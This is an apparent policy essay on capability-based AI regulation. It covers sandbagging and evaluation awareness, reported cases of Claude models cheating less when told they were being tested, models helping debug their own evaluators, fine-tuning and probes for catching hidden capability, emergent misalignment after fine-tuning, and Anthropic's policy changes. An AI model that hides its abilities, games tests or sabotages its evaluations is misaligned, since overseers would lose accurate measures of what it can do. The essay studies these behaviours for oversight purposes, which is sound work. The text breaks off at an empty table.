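A model that sandbags on its own initiative first has to notice that it is in a test, and current models often do. Researchers at Anthropic looked for signs of this in Claude Mythos 5.2 by reading the model's internal activity in transcripts of automated audits. A judge model then scored how far awareness of the test had influenced its behaviour. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached the level at which this awareness was connected to a concrete choice, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. But cheema complains that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. The model might have taken more care or hidden something.

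A small experiment on a closely related model gives direct evidence of changed behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, and in 7% after peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line had little effect on the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. The work took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but the difference is large.

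Cheating less isn't sandbagging. It might lower a model's score if the cheating would have fooled the grader, but the model isn't hiding any ability. To show underperformance, testers would need evidence that the same model does better on the same tasks in other conditions. The password provided that evidence in the experiments. Testers could adapt peralice's design by telling the model in half the runs that it is being tested for dangerous capabilities. If it consistently scored lower in those runs, that would be good evidence of sandbagging. Finding no drop would be much weaker evidence that it wasn't sandbagging, because the model might suspect a test in all the runs.

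This evidence clearly shows that current models often recognise tests, but not that they are hiding dangerous abilities. Their test awareness makes it much harder to defend Clymer's view, from January 2025, that models were barely capable of the deceptive reasoning that sandbagging requires, and that testers could therefore rely on prompting a version trained not to refuse.

Testers may also be losing their easiest way of catching sandbagging. *Evaluation Awareness*, a report from the policy institute IAPS, notes that much of what researchers know about sandbagging comes from reading the reasoning that models write out before answering. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that let monitors catch bad behaviour are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

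IAPS also points out that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex helped debug the systems that evaluated them. A misaligned model in that position could sabotage the test to produce a false result, and fine-tuning it on the test questions wouldn't correct that result if the scoring code was wrong.

Developers take seriously the possibility that a model can hide what it can do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The limitations it lists for that argument include the possibility that these capabilities are stronger, or test awareness more common, than Anthropic believes.

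### The circularity argument

When capability triggers a requirement to understand a model, a low score on capability tests is supposed to exempt the developer. But the score is trustworthy only if the model wasn't sandbagging, and behavioural tests may not be able to establish that. If only white-box evidence can establish it, the developer has to understand the model to qualify for the exemption.

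The problem applies only to low scores, because a model that demonstrates an ability goes into the higher tier without anyone looking inside it. In the invented three-tier standard, a model that scores 12 hours belongs above the 10-hour line if the tasks are sound, but a model that scores 8 hours may be hiding enough ability to belong there too.

The concern that a model is hiding its ability doesn't apply to every model with a low score. A model that can barely write working code is very unlikely to be carefully deceiving its testers. But the testers learned how weak it is from its test results, so at some level of ability this reassurance becomes circular.

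### Is fine-tuning enough?

One reply is that testers can fine-tune the model on the task without knowing what any of its weights do. They need either access to the weights or a developer willing to do the training for them.

The auditing game supports this reply more than the blue team's poor results suggest. The team lost because it had to detect sandbagging, by telling a model that was hiding ability from one that simply improved with training. A capability trigger depends only on the model's best performance, so it doesn't require that distinction. Training on one correct example from the same test recovered the hidden performance of both sandbagging models. Taylor and colleagues draw a similar conclusion and recommend that, for now, developers use this kind of training to remove any sandbagging, whether or not they can detect it.

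It will produce some false alarms, because training can also teach a model something new. Oak gained 35 points from a single example, although the password restored only 13. At tic-tac-toe, models could win by copying the moves in the example, because their opponent always played the same way. Varied test tasks would prevent such copying. A higher tier may be appropriate even for a model that learned to hack well from one worked example, because such a model is close to being dangerous.

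A company that can train a frontier model can afford the cost at the thresholds in the three-tier standard. The blue team could use up to sixteen examples per test. If human experts had to write them, sixteen 10-hour tasks would take 160 hours of skilled work, and sixteen 100-hour tasks would take 1,600 hours, which is most of a year for one person.

It's less clear that there will be good examples to train on. Fine-tuning a reasoning model on another model's solutions may disrupt its own way of reasoning and lower its score. Humans may be unable to write solutions that show the best a very capable model can do, and examples from an older model could leave much of the ability hidden, as they did in the password experiments. Reinforcement learning is the natural alternative for drawing out hacking ability, but neither it nor fine-tuning on examples is reliable yet for persuasion or research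 judgement.

Training on easier tasks and hoping the effect spreads isn't a good substitute. It worked on Cedar but failed completely on Oak, the more worrying case for a rule about specific dangers.

In a real evaluation, testers also have no password to check their results against. If fine-tuning doesn't raise the score, the model may lack the ability or the training may have failed. A developer could reduce this doubt by locking a known ability in a copy of its own model and asking testers who don't have the password to recover it. Clymer regards such stress tests as the strongest evidence that elicitation works, but notes that a model that sandbags naturally may underperform by a different mechanism from one that developers built to do so. Developers also can't lock an ability that they have never observed.

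Fine-tuning therefore lets evaluators find out what a model can do without first understanding it, for tasks with good examples and probably for many tasks with automatic grading. These tasks include much of hacking and software engineering, which are also the main source of time-horizon estimates. They don't include some of the abilities that rule-makers would most want to measure.

### Is a hidden ability easier to find than a hidden aim?

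Even if testers need white-box evidence for those remaining abilities, the trigger is circular only if trusting a low score takes evidence as demanding as the explanation required in the higher tier. That evidence may be much less demanding.

Testers checking a low score only have to know whether the model was holding back on particular questions, in transcripts they already have, while a developer verifying a model's aims has to show that it won't behave dangerously in situations nobody has tested. The probe that flagged Cedar was correct, even though it didn't show how Cedar worked or why it underperformed. So a rule could require a modest white-box check in the bottom tier and a real explanation in higher tiers.

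Current checks aren't very good, which weakens this reply. One useful result on Cedar, a failure on Oak and false alarms on two honest models wouldn't justify relying on a probe to clear any model. Natural sandbaggers could be easier for probes to catch, because a model that is deliberately deceiving someone may represent the deception more clearly than one that learned to imitate a weaker model by reflex. They could also be harder to catch if they don't represent their behavior as deception. Taylor and colleagues raise both possibilities, and no experiment has settled the question.

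But even a mediocre probe can help testers decide which models to examine more closely. Suppose that 5% of low-scoring models are sandbagging, and that a probe flags 80% of those and 20% of the rest. A flagged model has about a 17% chance of sandbagging (0.04 / 0.23), which is far too low to conclude that it is sandbagging but high enough to justify a careful round of fine-tuning. An unflagged model's chance falls to about 1%. These numbers are invented, and five models are too few to estimate the real rates. Whether 1% is low enough depends on what the model could do if the probe was wrong.

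If this reply is accepted, the bottom tier in the three-tier example, which requires only behavioural tests, would also need a white-box check for models that could plausibly be hiding capabilities. The rule would still have to specify which models those are without relying on their test scores.

### Measurements that the model can't influence

Training compute could reasonably determine whether testers have to fine-tune a model and probe it before anyone accepts a low score. A model can't change how many operations went into training it by performing badly on a test, so sandbagging can't exempt it from this check. Efficient algorithms and distillation, among other things, make compute a crude measure of capability, so it shouldn't decide whether a developer has to explain its model. But fine-tuning and probing are a light enough duty for a crude trigger.

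Results from weaker models provide another such measurement. In a simplified scheme that Hubinger sketches, the developer uses the trend in earlier test results to forecast whether the next model could cause a catastrophe, then uses the forecast to decide whether to train it. The new model can't influence a forecast made before it exists. If its measured time horizon is 8 hours when the trend predicted 20, testers have a reason to investigate. Clymer thinks it might be difficult for models to sandbag in a way that follows a smooth trend, though he warns that for many capabilities the trend is too irregular for a deviation to mean much. The forecast also depends on the earlier models not having sandbagged, which is more plausible the weaker they were.

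Ordinary use can also show that a model is more capable than its test results suggest. If a developer relies on a model for software tasks that take its engineers 40 hours, it shouldn't accept a test result that puts the model's limit at 8-hour tasks. A model could avoid this mismatch by performing worse in ordinary use too, but its developer would then try to train the weakness away.

These measurements don't help much when the dangerous ability is concealment itself, as it partly is in Google DeepMind's threshold for instrumental reasoning. Fine-tuning works poorly here because it may teach the skill it is meant to reveal. Clymer thinks that even GPT-2, a very weak model from 2019, could probably learn to misbehave only when "2024" appears in its prompt, so success after training would be little evidence of what the model could do before. Developers could limit this problem by separating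 the training tasks from the test tasks, but training would then fail to correct a model that sandbagged only on the test tasks, as it failed to correct Oak. For this capability, the circularity objection is largely right, and a low score shouldn't keep a model in a lower tier unless white-box evidence supports that score.

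## What if a model becomes more capable after it has been classified?

A model can become more capable after testers classify it, even if they measured its ability correctly and nobody does another large training run. Post-training enhancements are changes that improve a model after pre-training, its main training run, such as fine-tuning, a better scaffold or more computing time for each answer. Testers who leave out an existing enhancement will underestimate the model, but even careful testers can't use one that somebody invents a year later.

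### Who can improve a model

The developer has the most ways to make a model more capable after it has been classified. It can continue training the model with reinforcement learning, fine-tune it on new data, connect it to tools and let it reason for longer.

Customers who use the model over the internet usually can't change its weights, although some developers let them fine-tune it through a controlled service. They can still write better prompts, build scaffolds, add tools and run many copies at once. A thousand copies might split a large job, or all attempt the same difficult step until one succeeds.

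Anyone who has the weights, whether the developer published them or somebody stole them, can do everything the developer can, as far as their money, data and skill allow. They can also train away the model's refusals and run it where nobody is monitoring it.

People outside the company that developed a model can make it much more capable without any training. Google's researchers did this when they gave GPT-4 Turbo tools and room to reason on Meta's hacking tests. A rule based only on OpenAI's training runs would have missed this improvement.

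### Compute-equivalent gain

An extra 10% on a mathematics test and an extra 10% on a programming test may represent very different amounts of progress. To compare enhancements, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted them into training compute. Their compute-equivalent gain is

gain = C′ / C

where C is the compute that trained the model, and C′ is the compute that would have trained an unenhanced model to perform as well as the enhanced one. If a model with a web browser matches a model without one that took five times as much compute to train, the browser's gain is 5.

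They took results from papers about 14 enhancements and ran no experiments of their own. Often they could only set a lower bound on the gain. Toolformer, for example, is a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much compute to train, on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates, so the gain was equivalent to multiplying training compute by more than 20.

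In other cases they estimated how quickly scores rise with compute. One enhancement, which checked each step of a solution and not just its final answer, added 8 percentage points on a mathematics test. Training a model with 200 times as much compute had added 20 points on the same test. If scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of compute, a gain of 8 points is equivalent to multiplying training compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

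| Enhancement | Who could apply it | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost (share of training compute) | Running cost (multiple of the original) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to reason step by step | Any user | More than 9 on many tests | None | 10 |
| An agent scaffold that explores and revises its attempts | Any customer | More than 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 |
| Fine-tuning to use tools (Toolformer) | Anyone able to fine-tune the model | More than 20 on some tests | About 0.1% | 1 |
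| A second model that picks the best of 100 solutions | Anyone able to fine-tune a model | More than 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 |
| Training on a larger model's explanations | Anyone able to fine-tune the model, with access to a stronger one | About 10 on a range of tests | About 2.5% | 1 |

Most of the gains were above 5, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training compute. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used to train GPT-4 cost about $50 million. An enhancement costing 0.1% of that would need $50,000 of compute, which thousands of organisations could afford. They didn't estimate the labour cost, which could be much larger.

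The individual figures are quite unreliable. Researchers tend to publish the tests on which their method does best, and some of the models compared had used their training compute inefficiently, which exaggerates the gain. When extra compute barely helps with a task, even a modest enhancement looks enormous. For one set of mathematics problems, the logarithmic method gave a gain of 1.2 million, and the researchers doubted such figures. Gains can also be narrow, just as a calculator helps with very little besides arithmetic.

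The gains also can't simply be multiplied together, because two enhancements that each give a fivefold gain may correct the same mistakes. Davidson and colleagues expected diminishing returns but had too little data to measure them. Developers have since built several of these techniques into their models. For example, asking a current reasoning model to think step by step adds little, because its developer has already trained it to do so. The figures are therefore better read as evidence that cheap improvements have been large in the past than as a forecast for models released in late 2026.

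### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Reinforcement learning has become much more important since that survey. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek rewarded the base version of DeepSeek-V3 for correct answers to problems in mathematics, programming and other subjects. The model's score on a hard high-school mathematics competition rose from about 16% to 71%. Taking the most common of many answers to each question raised it to about 87%. By DeepSeek's accounts, the reinforcement learning took less than 5% as much chip time as training the base model. Adding 5% to the base model's 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP gives about 3.5 × 10^24, which is about a third of the EU's threshold.

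The additional training isn't always this small. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it said it had run reinforcement learning at the scale of pre-training.

Capability gained by using more compute per answer is harder to detect with a compute threshold, because it involves no further training. In AISI's hacking tests, where longer reasoning helps more than in many others, using 20 times as many tokens increased the strongest models' estimated time horizon about sevenfold. At two operations per parameter per token, a model with 100 billion parameters uses 10^19 FLOP to produce an answer of 50 million tokens. If training took 9 × 10^24 FLOP, a customer can get that longer answer using about a millionth of the training compute.

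### A fivefold gain below the threshold

The example model from the discussion of compute thresholds took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, 10% below the EU's threshold. Suppose an enhancement equivalent to a fivefold increase in training compute comes out a year later. On the tasks it helps with, the model now performs like one trained with 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 4.5 times the threshold, but its recorded pre-training compute is still 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

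Counting later training makes little difference if that training uses little compute. Fine-tuning that uses 1% as much compute as the original training would raise the total from 9 × 10^24 to 9.09 × 10^24 FLOP. The developer would have to add about 11% to reach 10^25 FLOP, and a new scaffold or longer reasoning would add nothing to the total.

Heim and Koessler nevertheless recommended in 2024 that regulators count only pre-training compute. They argued that the research linking compute to capability measures pre-training, and that fine-tuning usually used only about 1% as much compute (14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of). Developers and customers also fine-tune a model so often that recounting its compute each time would be impractical.

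The argument about size has become weaker. If a developer uses as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, the example model's total rises to 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and a rule that counted only pre-training would miss the increase. The practical objection still holds for small changes by many customers, but a developer can easily keep a running total of its own training compute. It is therefore sensible to include later training, although the total will not reflect the enhancements that need little compute.

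### How current rules treat modified models

Besides counting a developer's later training, California's SB 53 requires a new transparency report when the developer releases a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, according to the copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law largely lets the developer decide which modifications are substantial. Large developers must explain in their published frameworks how they decide, and must review the frameworks at least once a year.

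The law is less clear about outsiders who modify a model. It defines a frontier developer partly by how much computing power the developer has used or intends to use, which seems to leave out a company that fine-tunes somebody else's model using little computing power. The commentary *More on SB 53* criticised the legislation as unclear about modifications by third parties. SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, did address them. One version described in the California State Assembly's *SB 1047* analysis covered anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, far more than most enhancements need.

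When the original provider changes a model, the European Commission still treats it as the same model, so the provider adds any compute used for the changes to the model's total. If the model is already in the EU's higher class, the provider must also keep assessing and reducing its risks for as long as the model is in use. A provider that has won an exemption must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the exemption change substantially. This duty is the closest the EU comes to a trigger for later gains in capability, but it applies only to models that have already crossed the compute threshold.

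A large modification creates a new model, with a new provider, only if someone other than the original provider makes it. Under the guidelines, a modification is large enough if it used more than a third of the original model's training compute. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the draft and final guidelines, notes that the final version applies this test only to downstream companies. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission gives the same fraction and expects modifiers to become providers only in exceptional circumstances. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and the Commission describes the fraction as indicative, so it could judge an unusual case differently.

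The two treatments can give different results for the same training. If the provider of the example model adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and the provider must notify. If another company adds the same amount, it has used 22% as much compute as the original training, so it doesn't normally become the provider of a new model, and nobody has to notify.

A stricter limit also applies if a company can't find out or estimate the original model's compute. For a model outside the higher class, that limit is a third of 10^23 FLOP, about 90 times lower than the 3 × 10^24 that would apply to the example model if the company knew the model's compute. The stricter limit makes it harder to avoid the rule by not knowing the original model's compute, but compute is an equally poor measure of the modification's effect under either limit.

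| Change | What the EU's rules record | What SB 53 records |
|---|---|---|
| The developer trains the model further | Additional compute, and continuing risk assessment if the model is in the higher class | Additional compute, and a new report if the developer considers the change substantial |
| The developer adds tools or longer reasoning | No compute, but risk assessment continues for models in the higher class | No compute, and a new report only if the change counts as a substantially modified version |
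| A customer builds a better scaffold or runs many copies | No compute, and no new provider | No compute, and no new report |
| An outside company fine-tunes the model | Normally nothing, unless it uses more than a third of the original compute | Probably nothing, unless the company itself uses enough compute to be a frontier developer |

### How often should developers retest?

Repeated capability tests can catch enhancements that add no training compute. Some companies retest after a set amount of time, and others retest when something about the model or its use changes.

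In its first framework, from 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to retest models after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Its current framework has no fixed interval. Anthropic's 2025 policy required a full assessment once six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. Anthropic used calendar time because it had no better way to measure those improvements. It now publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. According to GovAI, these cover all of Anthropic's public models and the internal models that Anthropic believes pose significant additional risks.

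OpenAI's framework relies more on events to trigger reassessment. It requires a new assessment if the company releases a model in a new way that the old assessment no longer reasonably covers, for example by letting customers fine-tune it or by publishing its weights.

Retesting only on a fixed schedule can leave a model in the wrong tier for months. Suppose a model starts with a time horizon of 8 hours in the invented three-tier standard, and new scaffolds double that horizon each year. It passes the 10-hour threshold after about four months. Developers who test every six months will find out about two months late, when the horizon is already 11.3 hours (8 × 2^0.5). If one new scaffold produces the whole improvement in the first week, they will find out almost six months late.

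Retesting a model only after certain events depends on someone noticing those events. A developer knows when it has trained its model further, but may not hear about a customer's new scaffold for a long time. A rule could therefore require a short set of automated tests every month, and full tests after any substantial change to the weights, the tools or the usual token budget. The monthly tests should use the best scaffold publicly available at the time, not the one used for the original classification.

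### Deployments that stay fixed and deployments that change

In his Redwood Research essay, Clymer explains when retesting can work. He calls a deployment stationary if the model and its environment stay fixed. Real deployments change as scaffolds and training methods improve, but testers can treat each period between tests as stationary. They test under conditions at least as favourable to the model as the current ones, then test again when conditions change.

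This requires the model to stay on secure servers the developer controls. If new tests show that the model has become dangerous, the developer can add safeguards, restrict access or withdraw it. Davidson and colleagues also suggest that developers examine what customers send to the model and what it sends back, and cut off any risky enhancements they find.

But developers can see only part of what customers build. A scaffold runs on the customer's computers, so the developer sees only the separate requests it sends. A customer could also divide a harmful project among several companies' models, so no single developer sees all of it. Amateurs mostly use published methods that testers can read too, but a government might develop better scaffolds in secret.

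To meet an understanding requirement, the developer also needs time to produce the explanation. If retesting moves a hosted model into a higher tier, a regulator could let the developer keep running it in the meantime with fewer tools, smaller token budgets or fewer customers. Those limits would undo some of the enhancement that moved the model up a tier.

### Does an explanation survive modification?

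Suppose a developer uses white-box evidence to explain why its model doesn't disable monitoring, and then fine-tunes the model. The evidence is about the old weights. Whether the explanation still holds depends on what the fine-tuning changed, and the direct evidence on this is mixed.

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024), Nikhil Prakash and colleagues studied how a small language model tracks which object is in which box. They found the circuit responsible, then looked for it in versions of the model that others had fine-tuned, including some trained on arithmetic. Mostly the same circuit performed the task in every version, in roughly the same way. The fine-tuned models did better mainly because the circuit handled information about position better. An explanation of the original model would therefore have remained largely correct for the fine-tuned versions.

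That was a simple skill, but an understanding requirement is more about a model's aims. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which it wrote insecure code without telling the user. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. For example, it said that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave almost no misaligned answers. The effect disappeared when the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a class.

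An explanation of the original GPT-4o's good behaviour would therefore have failed after a small amount of training on an apparently unrelated subject. If each example were 500 tokens long, the whole set would total 3 million tokens. That is a five-millionth of the 15 trillion tokens used to train the example model, whereas the EU's test for treating a modified model as new is a third of the original training compute. Any size threshold low enough to catch a change like this would also catch nearly every other modification.

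However, researchers could still use some of the tools for explaining the model to find out what had changed, even though the old conclusion about its behaviour was wrong. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) compared models' internal activity before and after this kind of fine-tuning and found that a feature associated with toxic characters in text had become more active. Suppressing the feature reduced the misaligned answers, and strengthening it in an ordinary model produced them.

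A new scaffold doesn't change the weights, so a correct account of the model's circuits remains correct, but it may not explain what the whole system does. Suppose a developer argues that its model can't carry out a secret plan because it forgets everything between sessions. That argument fails if a scaffold gives the model permanent memory. If the developer has instead shown that the model has no inclination to make such plans, the argument may still hold, as long as it covers the much longer and stranger inputs the scaffold supplies. Small changes in context can matter a lot. For example, peralice found that one added line made Claude Fable 5.2 cheat much less.

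This is a practical reason why an explanation should cover the worst case, as Hubinger insists. An explanation that holds only for the inputs that were examined will need checking every time the model is given a new scaffold.

Developers couldn't practically start again after every update. If an explanation takes six months and the developer updates its model every month, the explanation will always be out of date. A workable rule would require the developer to state which weights each explanation describes and which conditions it covers. The developer would also turn its main evidence into automated checks, such as testing whether a circuit still causes the behaviour or whether worrying features have become more active. It would run these checks after every update and redo the explanation only if one failed. The auditing games showed how unreliable such checks can be, so developers should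 also run behavioural tests for unexpected changes, like the questions Betley and colleagues asked.

### When the weights are public

Retesting doesn't work well once a developer has published a model's weights. The developer may learn that a new method has made the model dangerous, but it can't withdraw the copies that other people hold. Nor could any red team plausibly match everyone who might experiment with public weights. Somebody therefore has to estimate, before release, how capable the model could become over the years people will use it.

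The EU's duties on risk still apply to open models in the higher class, and SB 53's definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to modify or copy. A regulator can therefore impose demands before an open model is released. Afterwards it could require the developer to explain the model more fully, but that would make existing copies safer only if the people running them acted on the explanation. Moving the duty to whoever modifies the model would reach large companies but not anonymous individuals, and a small company might not be able to explain a model someone else trained.

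Publishing a model's weights helps people understand it. Any researcher can then examine its internals, whereas the developer of a hosted model can choose who has that access. Outsiders may find a flaw the developer missed, and users who run the model unmodified can benefit from the discovery.

But an explanation of the model's aims gives little protection against people who retrain it. Even if the developer proved that its model had no inclination to help with a cyberattack, someone with the weights could train that inclination into it within a week. To guard against deliberate misuse, the developer would have to show that the model lacks the ability to help, even after determined fine-tuning and with better scaffolds than exist today. An understanding requirement for open models should therefore oblige developers to provide that evidence before release and explain how the unmodified model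 behaves.

A developer could make the forecast easier by hosting a model for a year before publishing its weights. During that year, the developer could observe how much new scaffolds and further training improved the model, and could still withdraw it. But researchers and small companies that depend on open weights would not get the model until it was a year old.

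## What if capability rises gradually and no test marks the crossing?

Frequent retesting helps only if the results show which side of a threshold a model is on. Anthropic, which published the first company framework of this kind in September 2023, has had the most time to find out whether they do. When its models came close to the thresholds, its tests often couldn't show whether the models had crossed them.

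### The precaution of May 2025

Until May 2025, Anthropic released every model under AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), its baseline set of protections. Anthropic trained these models to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and guarded their weights against opportunistic theft. The next level, ASL-3, required protections that could withstand sophisticated non-state attackers.

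That month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 without having determined that the model needed it. Its policy required ASL-3 unless testers could show that a model was far enough below the threshold. They had shown this for its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but not for Opus 4. They did rule out any need for the level above ASL-3. Anthropic kept the option of removing the new protections if later tests showed that the model didn't need them.

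The protections took substantial work. Classifiers monitored users' messages and the model's answers, and blocked a narrow class of weapons-related material. More than 100 security controls protected the weights. One limited how fast data could leave the company's secure systems, because stealing files that large takes a lot of bandwidth. The classifiers used some extra computing power and occasionally blocked legitimate questions, but Anthropic later judged the burden on the company reasonable, so a false alarm at this level would have done little harm.

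### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic had already begun to doubt that capabilities arrive in levels. In 2024 it stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as an automatic trigger, because it had decided that this ability, at the level originally set, didn't call for ASL-3. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define each level's tests before its models reached the level below. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), it did so because thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels".

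In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its whole policy, explaining that fixed capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected. In biology, for example, its models now pass most of the tests that it can run quickly and easily, so it can no longer argue strongly that a given model poses little risk. But those tests mostly measure what a model knows, not whether an amateur could use it to make a weapon, so Anthropic can't argue strongly that the risk is high either. It calls this a "zone of ambiguity".

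When Anthropic couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, it could still apply the stricter safeguards. The uncertainty was a bigger problem outside the company, because Anthropic had hoped to use each crossing to persuade governments and competitors to act. A company that can't tell whether its own model is dangerous has a weak basis for asking a whole industry to change.

Anthropic gave two other reasons. The first was that the political climate had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth, and federal safety policy had made little progress. The second was that the higher levels might require protections that no company could provide alone. RAND, a research institute, had concluded that security against the most capable states is not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be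 easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

The threshold for automated research has been just as hard to define. In February, Anthropic set it at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. It revised the definition in April and again in July, when it excluded cases where AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down, so that the overall pace of progress stays the same. Anthropic admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

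Anthropic's announcement in November that it had met this threshold was not based on a single test result. A few days earlier, METR had published an estimate of the company's pace of progress. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found capabilities at Anthropic advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling, measured against a slightly different baseline. The best outside estimate is therefore almost exactly at the threshold, with a range that extends well to either side.

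### A retreat, or an honest correction?

Many outsiders read the February rewrite as a retreat, mainly because Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, and so made future cooperation between AI companies and governments harder. He does credit the company with admitting this in advance. He also quotes Oliver Habryka, who considers the old policy unworkable but wants Anthropic to answer for abandoning it. Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

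Sam Bowman, who works at Anthropic, replied that the company had misjudged how the policy environment would develop, and that the new transparency commitments still matter to some extent. GovAI's commentators were fairly negative at first but became more positive. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they would rather it state its limits honestly than make a promise it wouldn't keep.

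Mowshowitz's most important objection for capability triggers is about testing. Much of the work on dangerous-capability tests assumed that a result could serve as the "if" in an if-then commitment. He concludes that such commitments don't work, and expects even Anthropic to fall back on "vibes" when its models pass the tests.

A capability trigger can work even when nobody knows whether a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic faced this ambiguity with Opus 4 in May 2025 and moved the model up a safety level, whose requirements it could meet. The ambiguity became a serious problem at the next level, which might have required a pause or security that nobody knows how to build.

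An understanding requirement could easily end up in the second situation, because existing methods may all fall short of its top tier. A developer that couldn't rule out that its model had reached that tier would have to stop, which would give it a strong reason to read ambiguous evidence in its own favour. If the requirement were law, the developer couldn't rewrite it, but a regulator with the same ambiguous evidence would have to defend a halt in public and perhaps in court.

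### Testing novices in a laboratory

Anthropic tried to resolve the ambiguity in biology by supporting a long laboratory trial, but found the results ambiguous too. The largest public trial of this kind, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), shows why. It recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly gave 77 of them access to the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology. The other 76 had only the ordinary internet. Participants in both groups worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions.

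Together, the tasks modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many participants completed the three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Participants received safety training but no protocols, and had to work out which materials to request from a list that included irrelevant ones.

Four people (5.2%) in the group with AI models completed all three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the group without them, a difference that chance could easily produce. The models seemed to help most with growing cells, where 69% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. They helped less with assembling DNA, partly because they often suggested the wrong sequences and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource.

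The trial doesn't show the models were harmless. Pooling the evidence from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A regulator who would raise a model's tier if it doubled an amateur's chances couldn't decide from this result. The trial could hardly have detected a doubling on the core tasks, because so few people finished them. By a standard approximation, detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would take about 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as took part.

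Hong and colleagues published their results on February 18, 2026, six months after the trial's last session. The trial was careful and informative about the models of mid-2025, but by the time anyone could act on the results, Anthropic had released two newer frontier models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which no participant had used.

### How far models move during a test

METR's latest estimate shows how quickly results go out of date. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that time horizons on METR's mostly software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Over six months that gives

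growth = 2^(6 / 3.6) ≈ 3.2

and over a year it gives about tenfold growth. Slightly less than eight months passed between the first session of the novice trial and its publication. If horizons had grown at this rate throughout, they would have risen about 4.5 times.

Software skill is different from biology skill, and there is no equally good measure of how fast models are improving at helping amateurs in a laboratory. But even if that ability grew only half as fast as software skill, doubling every 7.2 months, it would rise by almost 80% in six months.

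At METR's rate, the horizon of a developer's best model would grow from 10 to 100 hours in 12 months, crossing the whole middle tier of the invented three-tier standard. If the developer took six months to explain a model with a 10-hour horizon, its newest model would have a horizon of about 32 hours by then.

The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how long the ambiguity would last. Suppose a test can measure a model's horizon only to within a factor of two. Any result between 5 and 20 hours then leaves it unclear whether the model has passed 10 hours. Growing from 5 to 20 hours takes two doublings, or 7.2 months, and a developer might release several models in that time. Slower progress would lengthen this period, while faster progress would shorten it but also leave less time to prepare for what comes after.

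Anthropic has already had to choose between frequent tests and thorough ones. Its original policy called for a full assessment every three months. In 2024 it changed the interval to six months, with an earlier assessment if effective compute grew fourfold, because the shorter interval led its teams to run tests instead of improving them. At the current rate estimated by METR, horizons grow by a factor of about 1.8 in three months and 3.2 in six.

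Slow tests can still serve as a check on fast ones. In a trial, Hong and colleagues showed that models with expert-level benchmark scores helped novices much less than one would expect from those scores. Testers could run the same quick benchmarks on a newer model and see how much higher it scores than the models in the trial. This assumes that the relationship between benchmark scores and real help stays roughly the same, an assumption that becomes less safe as models change. A developer could also start a slow trial months before releasing a model, though the model might still improve during the trial.

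### Five small steps

A rule that compares each model only with its predecessor can miss gradual growth. Suppose a rule exempts any model less than 25% better than the one before it. A developer fully tests a model with an 8-hour horizon, then releases five more, each 20% better than the last and therefore exempt.

| Model | Time horizon (hours) | Gain over its predecessor | Gain over the last fully tested model |
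|---|---|---|---|
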